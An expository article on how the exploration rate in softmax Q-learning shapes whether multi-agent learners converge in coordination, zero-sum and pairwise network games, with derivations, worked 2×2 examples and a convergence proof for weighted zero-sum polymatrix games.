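# How exploration affects the convergence of learning agents in many-player coordination and zero-sum games

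## Games, learning agents and the exploration rate

Multi-agent learning is the study of decision-makers that improve by trial and error while their choices affect one another, as happens in economics, robotics and distributed computing. A single learner's estimates should improve with experience if its environment doesn't change, but this isn't assured in a group, because each agent's best choice depends on what the others are doing, and the others are learning too. Their joint behaviour may settle on a single pattern, settle on one of many depending on where it began, or never settle.

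The amount of random exploration strongly affects which of these cases occurs. In any game with finitely many players and actions, agents that explore enough converge to the same pattern of play from every starting point. For large games with randomly drawn payoffs, Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* that the exploration needed rises with the number of players and with how closely their interests agree. With very many players, a game of fully shared interests needs about twice as much exploration as a zero-sum game. Games with special structure can be exceptions. For networks of strictly competitive two-player games, Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) proved in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* that any positive amount of exploration is enough.

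### Games and payoffs

A game consists of p players, each with N actions, and a payoff to every player for each outcome, where an outcome is one choice of action by each player. The players choose simultaneously, collect their payoffs and play the same game again. A mixed strategy is the set of probabilities x₁, …, x_N with which a player chooses its actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, though sometimes only in mixed strategies.

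In a coordination game the payoffs are positively aligned. The plainest case gives both players the same payoff in every outcome (each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second's):

| | Second plays Heads | Second plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plays Heads | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| First plays Tails | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing Heads is an equilibrium, as is both choosing Tails, and the table gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Both players choosing by fair coin toss is also an equilibrium, with an average payoff of zero.

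In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Flipping the sign of the second player's payoffs turns the table above into matching pennies:

| | Second plays Heads | Second plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plays Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| First plays Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Now one player always has a reason to switch. If both show Heads, the second player gains by switching to Tails. The first then gains by switching to Tails too, and the cycle continues through all four cells. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose Heads or Tails with equal probability. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that a learner that can represent only deterministic choices cannot represent this solution and will keep cycling for as long as training lasts.

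Most games lie somewhere between these two. The payoff correlation c measures where: it is the correlation between two players' payoffs for the same outcome, which is 1 in the first table and −1 in the second. The stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by cooperating but each can catch a hare alone, is a less tidy case:

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
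| First hunts hare | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Across these four outcomes the correlation is only about 0.16, yet the game has two pure equilibria, just like the game with identical payoffs. So c describes how far the players' interests agree on average, but it does not determine the equilibria of any particular game. It is most informative about random games, whose payoffs are drawn once from a probability distribution and then stay fixed while the agents learn. In random games, c is a property of the distribution and helps predict the behavior of a typical game.

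With more than two players, c cannot reach −1. Suppose every player's payoff has variance v and every pair of players has correlation c. The sum of all p payoffs then has variance pv + p(p−1)cv. In a zero-sum game the sum is constant, so this variance is zero and c = −1/(p−1). That is −1 for two players, −1/2 for three and −1/10 for eleven. The negative correlation between any two players' payoffs therefore weakens as the number of players grows.

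### How the agents learn

The agents follow a simple form of Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a Q-value for every action, a running and discounted estimate of what that action pays, and revises all of them at each step:

Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + uᵢ(t)

Here uᵢ(t) is the expected payoff of action i against the other players' mixed strategies at time t. The rate of memory loss, α, is between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the agent adds up all past payoffs equally, and at α = 1 it counts only the latest one. If an action's payoff is always u and α > 0, its Q-value converges to u + (1−α)u + (1−α)²u + … = u/α.

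This rule is idealised in two ways. The agent finds out what payoff every action would have given, including the ones it did not take. It also sees average payoffs instead of single results, as if it played a very large number of rounds between updates. Practical learners usually have neither kind of information.

The agent turns its Q-values into a mixed strategy with the softmax rule:

xᵢ(t) = exp(βQᵢ(t)) / Σⱼ exp(βQⱼ(t))

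The parameter β is the intensity of choice. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely whatever their Q-values, and when β is large the agent almost always plays the action with the highest Q-value. In an example from Garrido-Merchán with three actions valued at 1, 0.5 and 0, the agent plays the best action with probability 51% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 10.

### From learning steps to the Q-learning dynamics

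These two rules define a process that moves in discrete steps. Most of the theory concerns the Q-learning dynamics, the smooth version of this process that results when the steps become very small. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, give the derivation for two players, and the same method works for any number.

The first step removes the Q-values. Softmax makes exp(βQᵢ(t)) proportional to xᵢ(t), with the same constant for every action. Putting the update into the softmax rule for time t+1 therefore gives

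xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t)^(1−α) · exp(βuᵢ(t)) / Z(t)

where Z(t) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln xᵢ(t+1) − ln xᵢ(t) = βuᵢ(t) − α ln xᵢ(t) − ln Z(t)

Now divide by β, and rescale time so that one learning step lasts β units. The left side becomes the change in ln xᵢ per unit of time. Let α and β both shrink to zero while their ratio T = α/β stays fixed, and the left side becomes a derivative. The term containing Z is the same for all actions, and the requirement that the probabilities keep adding up to one determines it. The result is

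dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (uᵢ − ū) − T ( ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ ) ]

where ū = Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ is the agent's average payoff. There is one such equation for every action of every player, and the payoffs uᵢ tie them together because they depend on what the other players do.

The first bracket is the exploitation term. It raises the probability of actions whose payoff is above the agent's current average and lowers the probability of the rest. When T = 0, only this term remains, and the equation becomes the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. The second bracket is the exploration term. It compares the logarithm of an action's probability with the average of those logarithms, pushing rare actions up and common ones down, and it is zero when all actions are equally likely. As xᵢ approaches zero, −ln xᵢ grows without limit, so for any positive T the upward push eventually exceeds any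 payoff disadvantage, and no action in a finite game dies out.

Comparing two actions makes the role of T plainer still. Subtracting the equation for ln xⱼ from the one for ln xᵢ leaves

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (uᵢ − uⱼ) − T ln(xᵢ/xⱼ)

The payoff gap uᵢ − uⱼ increases the agent's preference for i over j, measured on a logarithmic scale, while forgetting makes that preference decay at rate T. If the gap closes, the old preference shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/T units of time. If the gap stays constant, the preference levels off at (uᵢ − uⱼ)/T. A gap of 1 then gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 when T = 1, and about 55 to 1 when T = 0.25. T is therefore both a rate of forgetting and a degree of randomness. An agent that forgets quickly never builds up a strong enough preference for one action to play it nearly all the time, and an outside observer cannot tell it from an agent that remembers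 well but chooses more randomly.

T trades off against payoff gaps in the equation, so it has the same units as the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on where the agents settle as halving T. A statement such as "T = 0.5 is enough" therefore means little unless the scale of the payoffs is also given.

People seem to explore rather little by this measure. The update and softmax rules are a special case of experience-weighted attraction, a model that the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho fitted to laboratory play. Galla and Farmer took a ratio α/β of about 0.03 from pooled laboratory data, though the ratio varied considerably between games and the games had few actions.

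### Where learning can come to rest

At a resting point all the probabilities stop changing. If every action has positive probability, the square bracket in the dynamics must be zero for each one, and solving for xᵢ gives

xᵢ = exp(uᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/T)

This looks like the softmax rule, except that the payoffs uᵢ depend on the other players' strategies, which must satisfy the same condition at the same time. A set of strategies that meets it for every player is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Their general definition, which *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) restates, allows any continuous response that gives better actions higher probability and leaves no action at zero. Q-learning produces the softmax version. Leonardos and colleagues show that every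 game has at least one such equilibrium when all players explore. Pure strategies are also trivially fixed points of the dynamics, because an action with zero probability stays at zero. In a finite game they are unstable for any positive T, so learners that start with some probability on every action do not converge to them.

In the formula, every uᵢ/T shrinks towards zero as T grows, so each player approaches uniform play, 1/N on each action, in any game. As T falls towards zero, the probability of any action with a lower payoff than the best one also falls towards zero, and every limit of the equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán traced the equilibrium between these two limits in a lopsided version of matching pennies. The first player receives 2 if both choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second and −1 otherwise, and the second player receives the negative of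 that. In the Nash equilibrium, each player picks the first action with probability 0.4.

| Exploration rate T | First player's probability of the first action | Second player's probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.387 |
| 0.05 | 0.404 | 0.396 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 |

In the example, two actions with equal payoffs in the limit still get probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, because payoffs in an equilibrium change with the strategies. *EvoQRE* (2026), which applies the concept to traffic simulation, uses a common shorthand that describes the low-exploration limit as uniform play over the best actions. That description is correct when the payoffs are fixed, but it does not always hold in an equilibrium.

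At any positive T, a QRE is a Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each player also earns a bonus of T times the entropy of their own strategy. The entropy, −Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ, measures how evenly the strategy spreads its probability. When learning converges, exploration shifts the point it converges to, and the shift grows with T.

### Three outcomes and two kinds of failure

A game always has a QRE, but it may have several, and learning may not approach any of them. That leaves three outcomes:

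- The agents reach the same resting point from every start.
- They always come to rest, but at one of several points, depending on the start.
- They never come to rest. Their strategies repeat a loop (a limit cycle) or wander without repeating (chaos), in which case tiny differences between two starts grow exponentially.

Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, found all three outcomes in games where many players, each with two actions, play against one another in pairs. With plenty of exploration, there was a single resting point. With little exploration, there were many resting points when the players' interests mostly agreed, and the strategies never settled when their interests mostly conflicted. In one simulated game with 100 players and moderate competition, at T = 0.3 every player ended up choosing the two actions with equal probability, while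 at T = 0.1, with the same payoffs, the strategies kept fluctuating.

When learning never settles, action probabilities can swing widely. Galla and Farmer simulated two players with 50 actions each and saw actions become highly probable in short bursts, then fall to probabilities as low as 10⁻⁷². In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) found chaos even with two players and two actions each, in games related to matching pennies, although they used sizeable learning steps rather than the smooth dynamics.

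Having several resting points is a less obvious problem. *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes many agents with aligned pairwise interests that freeze into one of exponentially many resting points when the exploration rate T is low. Each point is stable under the agents' learning rule but worse for the group than the best available arrangement. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2023) introduced this model in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, where they distinguish between learning that gets stuck in a sub-optimal state and learning that never settles.

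Not every author is so careful, and "fails to converge" can mean either that agents never settle or that they settle in different places from different starts. In ordinary usage a process converges if it stops changing, so two agents who always lock on to Heads or Tails converge every time. Much of this literature also requires them to reach the same resting point from every start, which these agents don't do. Chan and colleagues list non-convergence and the choice between equilibria as separate shortcomings of Q-learning. But when the exploration rate T is above the critical value they calculate, learning reaches the same resting point from every start, which rules out both. Below it, agents in their coordination games still settle, but at a point that depends on where they start.

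Below the critical exploration rate, behaviour never stabilises in a typical random game with strongly conflicting interests, while in one with shared interests it stabilises at a point that depends on where the agents start. Full coordination needs about twice as much exploration to remove this dependence as a many-player zero-sum game needs to stabilise. Someone who needs steady behaviour and does not mind which equilibrium the agents reach may therefore not need the higher rate.

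Simulations can only approximate these categories. Chan and Galla ran 20 games at each setting, with 40 starts per game and at most 50,000 steps per run. They counted a run as settled when successive strategies differed by less than 10⁻⁶ for five steps in a row, and treated two end points as the same if they lay within 0.01 of each other. The 40 starts may all miss a second fixed point if few starting strategies lead to it. A run that has not settled when the simulation ends might also have settled later. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) saw long stretches of chaotic-looking play suddenly settle at a fixed point.

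### Converting the notation

Papers use different letters for the same quantities. N and λ are especially easy to misread, because N is sometimes the number of players, and λ is the exploration rate in one paper and its inverse in others.

| Work | Exploration rate T | Players p | Actions N | Payoff correlation c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | T = α/β | p | N | Γ/(p−1) |
| Sanders and colleagues | 1/r = α/β | p | N | Γ/(p−1) |
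| Galla and Farmer | 1/r = α/β | 2 | N | Γ |
| Pangallo and colleagues | α/β, "irrationality" | 2 | 2 | Γ |
| Leonardos and colleagues | T_k, one for each agent | n | may differ by player | not used |
| Chan and Galla | λ = α/β | N | 2 | Γ, for each pair |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | 1/β | N | 2 | set by ε for each pair: ε = 0 gives 1, ε = 2 gives −1 |
| Garrido-Merchán | 1/λ, also τ | n | may differ by player | not used |
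| *EvoQRE* | 1/λ | N | may differ by player | not used |

The entry for Garnier-Brun and colleagues is 1/β because their update rule, Q(t+1) = (1−α)Q(t) + α × payoff, averages payoffs instead of adding them up. An action whose payoff is always u then ends with a Q-value of u rather than u/α, so the exploration rate no longer includes the factor α. Leonardos and colleagues also average payoffs. The two versions have the same resting points when T is the same.

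In large random games, when opponents spread their play over many actions, each player's expected payoff averages over more outcomes, so the payoff gaps between actions shrink in proportion to 1/√(N^(p−1)). Sanders et al. and Chan et al. measure T relative to this scale, so their thresholds are not raw values of α/β.

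## Why two coordinating agents need more exploration than two opponents

With two agents and two actions each, the Q-learning dynamics reduce to two short equations. If the stakes in the earlier games are a instead of 1, the agents in the coordination game of Heads and Tails reach the same resting point from every start only if T is at least a, while any T above zero is enough for the opponents in matching pennies.

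### The dynamics in log-odds

An agent that plays Heads with probability x has log-odds z = ln(x/(1−x)) for Heads. At z = 0 it plays both actions equally often, and at z = 3 the odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of Heads. The difference between the two action probabilities, m = x − (1−x), also measures how strongly the agent favors Heads, and runs from −1 (always Tails) to 1 (always Heads). The two measures are related by m = tanh(z/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

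Against agent 2's mixed strategy, agent 1 expects a·m₂ from Heads and −a·m₂ from Tails, a gap of 2a·m₂. Putting this gap into the earlier equation for the preference between two actions gives

dz₁/dt = 2a·tanh(z₂/2) − T·z₁

dz₂/dt = ±2a·tanh(z₁/2) − T·z₂

with a plus sign for coordination and a minus sign for matching pennies. That sign is the only difference between the two games.

The term −T·z is the decay from forgetting, which here pulls each agent back towards even play. The payoff term can't exceed 2a in size because tanh stays between −1 and 1, so any lean beyond 2a/T shrinks, whatever the other agent does.

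### Small leans away from even play

Even play is a resting point of both games at every T, but learning only stays there if small leans die out. For small z, tanh(z/2) is close to z/2, and the equations become

dz₁/dt ≈ a·z₂ − T·z₁

dz₂/dt ≈ ±a·z₁ − T·z₂

In the coordination game, adding the two equations shows that the shared lean z₁ + z₂ grows at rate a − T. Subtracting them shows that the disagreement z₁ − z₂ always shrinks, at rate T + a. If both agents lean slightly towards Heads, each raises the other's payoff from Heads, so both lean further, while exploration pushes them back towards even play. When T < a, the payoff effect is stronger, and even play is unstable.

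In matching pennies, the growth rates are the complex numbers −T ± ia. The imaginary part means that the agents' strategies rotate, in a smooth version of the cycle through the game's four cells. When one agent leans toward an action, the other agent's response eventually reverses that lean.

The squared distance from even play, z₁² + z₂², shows this exactly. Agent 1's payoffs change it in proportion to a·z₁z₂ and agent 2's in proportion to −a·z₁z₂, so the two effects cancel. Only the exploration terms are left, and they shrink the distance in proportion to e^(−Tt). The payoffs rotate the pair of leans around even play once every 2π/a units of time without changing the distance, so the agents spiral in to even play for any positive T.

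### Where learning ends up

Small leans do not determine where coordinating agents go after leaving even play. At a resting point of the coordination game both agents must have the same lean. (If z₁ were larger than z₂, the payoff term would be larger for agent 2, which would make z₂ the larger one.) Setting the rates of change to zero then gives

m = tanh(a·m/T)

The right-hand side has slope a/T at m = 0 and flattens as m moves away from 0 in either direction. If T ≥ a, the two sides meet only at m = 0. If T < a, they also meet at one positive and one negative value of m. As T falls below a, the single stable outcome splits into two stable ones with an unstable one between them. This is called a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of its graph. The table gives the results for a = 1.

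| T | Coordination: growth rates at even play | Coordination: long-run play | Matching pennies: growth rates at even play | Matching pennies: long-run play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and −1 | Both approach always Heads, or both always Tails | ±i | Circles for ever |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and −1.5 | Both favour the same action, with probability 0.98 | −0.5 ± i | Even play |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and −1.9 | Both favour the same action, with probability 0.76 | −0.9 ± i | Even play |
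| 1.5 | −0.5 and −2.5 | Even play | −1.5 ± i | Even play |

At T = 0.5 the two stable outcomes are at m ≈ ±0.957. They are stable because tanh has nearly levelled off there, so a slightly stronger lean by one agent barely changes the other's payoffs. The growth rates there are about −0.42 and −0.58. The two outcomes also move apart quickly as T falls below the threshold. At T = 0.9, 10% below it, each agent already plays its favoured action three times out of four.

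Which outcome the agents reach depends on the sign of z₁ + z₂ at the start. If one agent starts by playing Heads 80% of the time and the other 30%, their log-odds are 1.39 and −0.85. The sum is positive, so both end up favouring Heads. If the sum is exactly zero, the agents converge to 50–50 play, even when T is below a. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) describes the same exception in the Hawk–Dove game, where each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other's action. The exception hardly matters in practice, because noise from sampling actions breaks the balance and sends the players to one of the lopsided outcomes.

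In matching pennies at T = 0, the product x₁(1−x₁)x₂(1−x₂) stays constant, which keeps the agents' strategies on a closed loop around even play. Each agent's probability of playing Heads averages exactly one half over a loop, because z₁ can return to its starting value only if m₂ averages zero, and z₂ only if m₁ does. The averages therefore match the Nash equilibrium, although the strategies never settle. Sato and Crutchfield showed in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (2003) that zero-sum learning without memory loss is Hamiltonian, which means it has the mathematical form of a frictionless mechanical system such as an ideal pendulum.

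Exploration adds the friction. Define L = −ln[16·x₁(1−x₁)x₂(1−x₂)], which is zero at even play and positive everywhere else. In matching pennies,

dL/dt = −T(z₁m₁ + z₂m₂)

Since z and m always have the same sign, L falls until both agents play evenly. Matching pennies therefore converges to even play from every start in which both agents give each action some probability. This is the simplest case of the network result by Leonardos and colleagues. Exploration also damps learning in a two-state version of matching pennies, where *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) found chaos without exploration.

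The friction from exploration can be very weak. With a = 1, one cycle around even play shrinks a small deviation from it by a factor of about 23 at T = 0.5, but by only 6% at T = 0.01. A short simulation at such a low exploration rate looks like a permanent cycle. In *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) believe that an earlier study mistook slow convergence for limit cycles.

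Kianercy and Galstyan's argument rules out cycles in every game with two players and two actions, as long as both agents explore. In the plane with axes z₁ and z₂, the dynamics shrink the area of any patch of starting points at rate 2T, whatever the payoffs are. A closed loop would have to keep the area inside it constant, so there can't be one, and every path must end at a resting point. This argument only works in a plane, because with more players or actions, a shrinking volume can still collapse onto a cycle or a chaotic set. It also depends on the softmax rule. They contrast their result with earlier work on ε-greedy agents, which play the action with the highest Q-value except for a fixed share of random choices, and which sometimes never settled, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

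### Unequal incentives

Suppose agent 1 gains b₁ from a match and loses b₁ from a mismatch, while agent 2 gains or loses b₂. The growth rates at even play become −T ± √(b₁b₂), so the critical exploration rate in a coordination game is the geometric mean of the two stakes. Stakes of 4 and 0.25 require T = 1, just like stakes of 1 and 1. If agent 2 has no stake, the critical rate is zero, because a deviation from even play can grow only if each agent responds to the other. Agent 2 drifts to even play whatever agent 1 does, and agent 1 then has nothing to respond to.

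If b₁ and b₂ have opposite signs, the square root is imaginary and the agents' strategies rotate, as in matching pennies. If both are negative, both agents do better when their actions mismatch. Swapping the names of one agent's actions turns this into a coordination game, so the threshold is the same.

If the agents explore at different rates, T₁ and T₂, even play is the only resting point of the coordination game when T₁T₂ ≥ b₁b₂, so one agent can make up for another's low exploration by exploring more.

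A test that measures only how strongly the agents influence each other cannot distinguish reinforcement from rotation. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) proves a general condition of this kind for softmax systems. With equal stakes, the condition is T > a in both games, whereas the standard older estimate requires T > 2a. The new condition is exact for coordination but far stricter than necessary for opponents who adjust gradually in matching pennies. It is still useful in that game because it also covers agents that jump straight to their softmax response in every round. Near even play, each jump multiplies their distance from it by a/T, so these agents spiral outwards when T is below a.

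### All games with two players and two actions

So far, neither action has had an advantage against a partner who plays both actions equally often. In general, agent 1's payoff gap is 2(b₁m₂ + g₁), where 2g₁ is the advantage of its first action against such a partner. The same holds for agent 2, with b₂ and g₂. The eight payoffs affect learning here only through b₁, g₁, b₂ and g₂. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2022) uses these four numbers to sort the games into four classes. Kianercy and Galstyan's analysis gives the resting points of each class when both agents have the same T.

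| Class | Condition | Example | Resting points of smooth learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-solvable | g₁ larger in size than b₁, or g₂ than b₂ | Prisoner's dilemma | One at any T > 0 |
| Coordination | Otherwise, b₁ and b₂ both positive | Stag hunt | Two stable ones at low T, one at high T |
| Anticoordination | Otherwise, b₁ and b₂ both negative | Hawk–Dove | Two stable ones at low T, one at high T |
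| Cyclic | Otherwise, b₁ and b₂ of opposite sign | Matching pennies | One at any T > 0 |

The last row holds only for very small learning steps. Pangallo and colleagues calculated that with α = β = 0.8, and so T = 1, 50/50 play in matching pennies becomes unstable once the stakes exceed about 1.22.

The payoff correlation c changes how common each class of game is. Pangallo and colleagues drew 10,000 random payoff tables for the 2017 version of their taxonomy and found that dominance-solvable games were the most common class at every value of c. Counting the possible orderings of the payoffs gives the exact shares at c = 0, 1 and −1. At c = 0, three quarters of games are dominance-solvable, one eighth are cyclic, and one eighth are coordination or anticoordination games. At c = 1, a third are coordination or anticoordination games and none are cyclic. At c = −1, a third are cyclic and none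 are coordination or anticoordination games. So even when the players have identical payoffs, two thirds of random games this small are dominance-solvable and have a single resting point at any positive T.

An advantage for one action also changes how the second outcome disappears. In the stag hunt from the previous section, b = 0.75 and g = −0.25 for both players, with stag as the first action. The g term lowers the critical exploration rate from 0.75 to about 0.32. As T rises to this value, the stable outcome near joint stag hunting meets the unstable one and both vanish (a saddle-node bifurcation). The hunters then jump to the remaining outcome, where each hunts hare more than 99% of the time. Kianercy and Galstyan found that most coordination games lose the second outcome abruptly like this, and that the continuous split requires a special balance between the payoffs.

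The outcome that survives is the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game, this is the outcome whose action has the higher average payoff against a partner who chooses each action equally often. Here hare averages 3 against such a partner and stag averages 2.5, so hare survives, although both agents would do better hunting stag together. In Kianercy and Galstyan's stag hunt, two stag hunters get 6 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the partner gets 3. Stag is risk-dominant with these payoffs, so it survives.

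Lowering T again does not undo the jump. In a stag hunt simulated by Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, the agents started near the better outcome, raised their exploration and then reduced it to zero, but they stayed at hare. When the players' interests are aligned like this, one player can cause the switch by exploring enough. In the battle of the sexes, where both want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, the result depended on when and how strongly each agent explored.

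More exploration can even create a second stable outcome if the agents explore at different rates. Kianercy and Galstyan found this in some games with only one Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose agent 1's first action is better than its second by 1.1 if agent 2 plays its own first action, and by 0.1 if not. Agent 2 hardly explores, and it prefers its first action only when agent 1 plays its first more than 80% of the time. When agent 1's exploration rate T₁ is 0.05, agent 1 plays its first action more than 80% of the time whatever agent 2 does, so there is one stable outcome. At T₁ = 0.3, agent 1 plays its first action 98% of the time if agent 2 plays its own first action and 58% if not, so there are two stable outcomes. At T₁ = 1, agent 1 stays below 80% either way, and there is again only one. In a game with two players and two actions, more exploration cannot create a second outcome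 if both agents explore at the same rate.

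## Zero-sum games built from pairs: any positive exploration suffices

Without exploration, the two players' strategies in matching pennies circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, so any positive amount of exploration is enough to make them converge. The same holds in networks of any size if the players interact in pairs and a weighted sum of their payoffs is always zero.

### Pairwise games and weights

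In a pairwise (polymatrix) game, the players are the nodes of a network and each link is a two-player game. A player chooses one action, plays it against every neighbour at once and receives the sum of the payoffs. The game is weighted zero-sum if there are positive constants w₁, …, w_p such that

Σₖ wₖUₖ(x) = 0

for every set of mixed strategies x, where Uₖ is player k's total expected payoff. The weights allow for players who count in different units. If the second player always receives −2 times what the first receives, weights of 2 and 1 make the total zero. In games with two players and two actions, weights can balance any b₁ and b₂ of opposite sign. Any remaining imbalance can be removed by adding payoffs that a player's own choice doesn't affect, which leaves learning unchanged. All such games therefore behave like weighted zero-sum games.

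The individual links don't have to be zero-sum. In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues give the example of evaders who each pick an exit and inspectors who each watch one exit in their own area. An inspector wins 1 for each evader caught, and an evader who gets away wins 1. The payoffs on a single link have no fixed total, but all the payoffs together always add up to the number of evaders. Subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum. Cai and colleagues proved that any zero-sum pairwise game can be rewritten, without changing any player's payoff in any outcome, so that each link has a constant total and these constants add up to zero.

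### The theorem and its proof

Leonardos and colleagues proved that if every agent in a weighted zero-sum pairwise game has T above zero, the game has exactly one QRE. The Q-learning dynamics converge to it exponentially fast from every start that gives each action some probability. This holds for any number of agents, even if they explore at different rates.

The proof tracks the distance between the agents' current strategies x and a QRE, written x*. For agent k, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

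D(x*ₖ‖xₖ) = Σᵢ x*ₖᵢ ln(x*ₖᵢ/xₖᵢ)

which is zero when the two strategies are the same and positive otherwise. (The quantity L used earlier for matching pennies is twice the sum of the two agents' divergences.) Only xₖᵢ changes over time, so substituting the Q-learning dynamics gives

dD(x*ₖ‖xₖ)/dt = (xₖ − x*ₖ)·[uₖ(x) − Tₖ ln xₖ]

Here uₖ(x) lists the expected payoffs of agent k's actions, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up.

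At the QRE, the softmax condition makes uₖᵢ(x*) − Tₖ ln x*ₖᵢ the same for every action i. The entries of xₖ − x*ₖ add up to zero, so their product with this constant list is also zero, and subtracting it changes nothing. This leaves

dD(x*ₖ‖xₖ)/dt = (xₖ − x*ₖ)·[uₖ(x) − uₖ(x*)] − Tₖ[D(x*ₖ‖xₖ) + D(xₖ‖x*ₖ)]

The exploration term always reduces the distance. The payoff term can have either sign for a single agent, but its weighted sum over all agents is zero. Multiplying out that sum gives four parts:

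- the total payoff when everyone plays x, which is zero
- the total payoff when everyone plays x*, which is also zero
- minus the total when each agent's xₖ meets the other agents' x*
- minus the total when each agent's x*ₖ meets the other agents' x.

Leonardos and colleagues use the rewriting by Cai and colleagues to show that the last two parts cancel. There is also a shorter way. Suppose every agent plays halfway between xₖ and x*ₖ. Because payoffs are sums over pairs, the total payoff at this halfway point is a quarter of all four totals added together. It must be zero, and the first two totals are zero, so the other two cancel. Only exploration is left:

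d/dt Σₖ wₖD(x*ₖ‖xₖ) = −Σₖ wₖTₖ[D(x*ₖ‖xₖ) + D(xₖ‖x*ₖ)]

The weighted distance therefore falls everywhere except at x*. A second QRE is impossible, because the agents' strategies would not change there and the distance could not fall. The distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−T_min·t), where T_min is the lowest exploration rate in the group.

The number of agents enters the formula only through the initial distance and has little effect on the time needed. For agents with two actions, equal weights and T = 0.1 who start at even play, the formula guarantees a total distance below 0.01 after about 65 units of time with 10 agents, and after about 111 with 1,000. Lowering exploration has a much larger effect, since at T = 0.001 both times are a hundred times longer.

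The proof would also work if the payoff term were negative. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) uses this to derive the theorem as a special case of a result on weighted monotone games, where the weighted payoff term is zero or negative for any two sets of strategies.

### When only some agents explore

An agent with T = 0 does nothing to reduce the distance to the equilibrium, so that distance may stop shrinking before every agent reaches it. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the game links the agents that don't explore to those that do.

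In two-player games, exploration by one agent can be enough for convergence. Leonardos and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors with one agent not exploring (T = 0) and the other at six exploration rates, including zero, for 20 million steps of 0.0003 time units. When neither agent explored, their strategies cycled around even play, where each action is equally likely. At every positive rate, the strategies moved towards even play, although at the two lowest rates they were still spiralling in when the simulation ended. The exploring agent can stay at even play only if its three actions have the same expected payoff, which requires the other agent to play evenly too.

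They found the same in a lopsided matching pennies game. The first player receives 2 if both choose the same action, −2 if only the first chooses Heads and 0 if only the second does. The second player receives −2 times as much. In the Nash equilibrium, the first plays Heads with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. If only the second player explores, at first only the first player's strategy shifts. The first player can mix only if both its actions have the same expected payoff, which requires the second to keep playing Heads with probability 2/3. Their formula puts the first player's probability of Heads at (4 − T₂ ln 2)/12, where T₂ is the second player's exploration rate. This probability falls to zero at T₂ ≈ 5.8, and the second player's strategy moves towards even play only beyond that point.

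Exploration by several agents was not enough in a network. Leonardos and colleagues placed learners in a chain between one agent that always plays Heads and another that always plays Tails. Each learner gains 1 for matching the next agent and 1 for not matching the previous one, and loses 1 each time it fails. With an odd number of learners, this game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. The odd-numbered learners play Tails, and each even-numbered learner can mix Heads and Tails in any proportion, because either choice wins against one neighbour and loses against the other.

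The table shows what happened with seven learners in 100 runs at each setting.

| Who explored | Outcome across the runs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Odd-numbered learners always ended at Tails, even-numbered ones at different mixtures |
| Learners 1 to 3 | Strategies of learners 4 and 6 and payoffs of learners 3, 5 and 7 varied between runs |
| All seven | The same strategies and payoffs every time |

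Learner 3's payoff varied even though learner 3 was exploring. Partial exploration can also leave some agents changing their strategies forever. For example, if four agents play two separate games of matching pennies and only one pair explores, the other pair keeps cycling.

### How exploration selects an equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium, so it hardly matters which one the agents reach. Cai and colleagues show that in networks, a player's payoff can differ between equilibria. In the chain with three learners, the middle one can play Heads with any probability q in a Nash equilibrium. The outer learners then receive 2(1−q) and 2q, so their payoffs always total 2 but can be split in any way.

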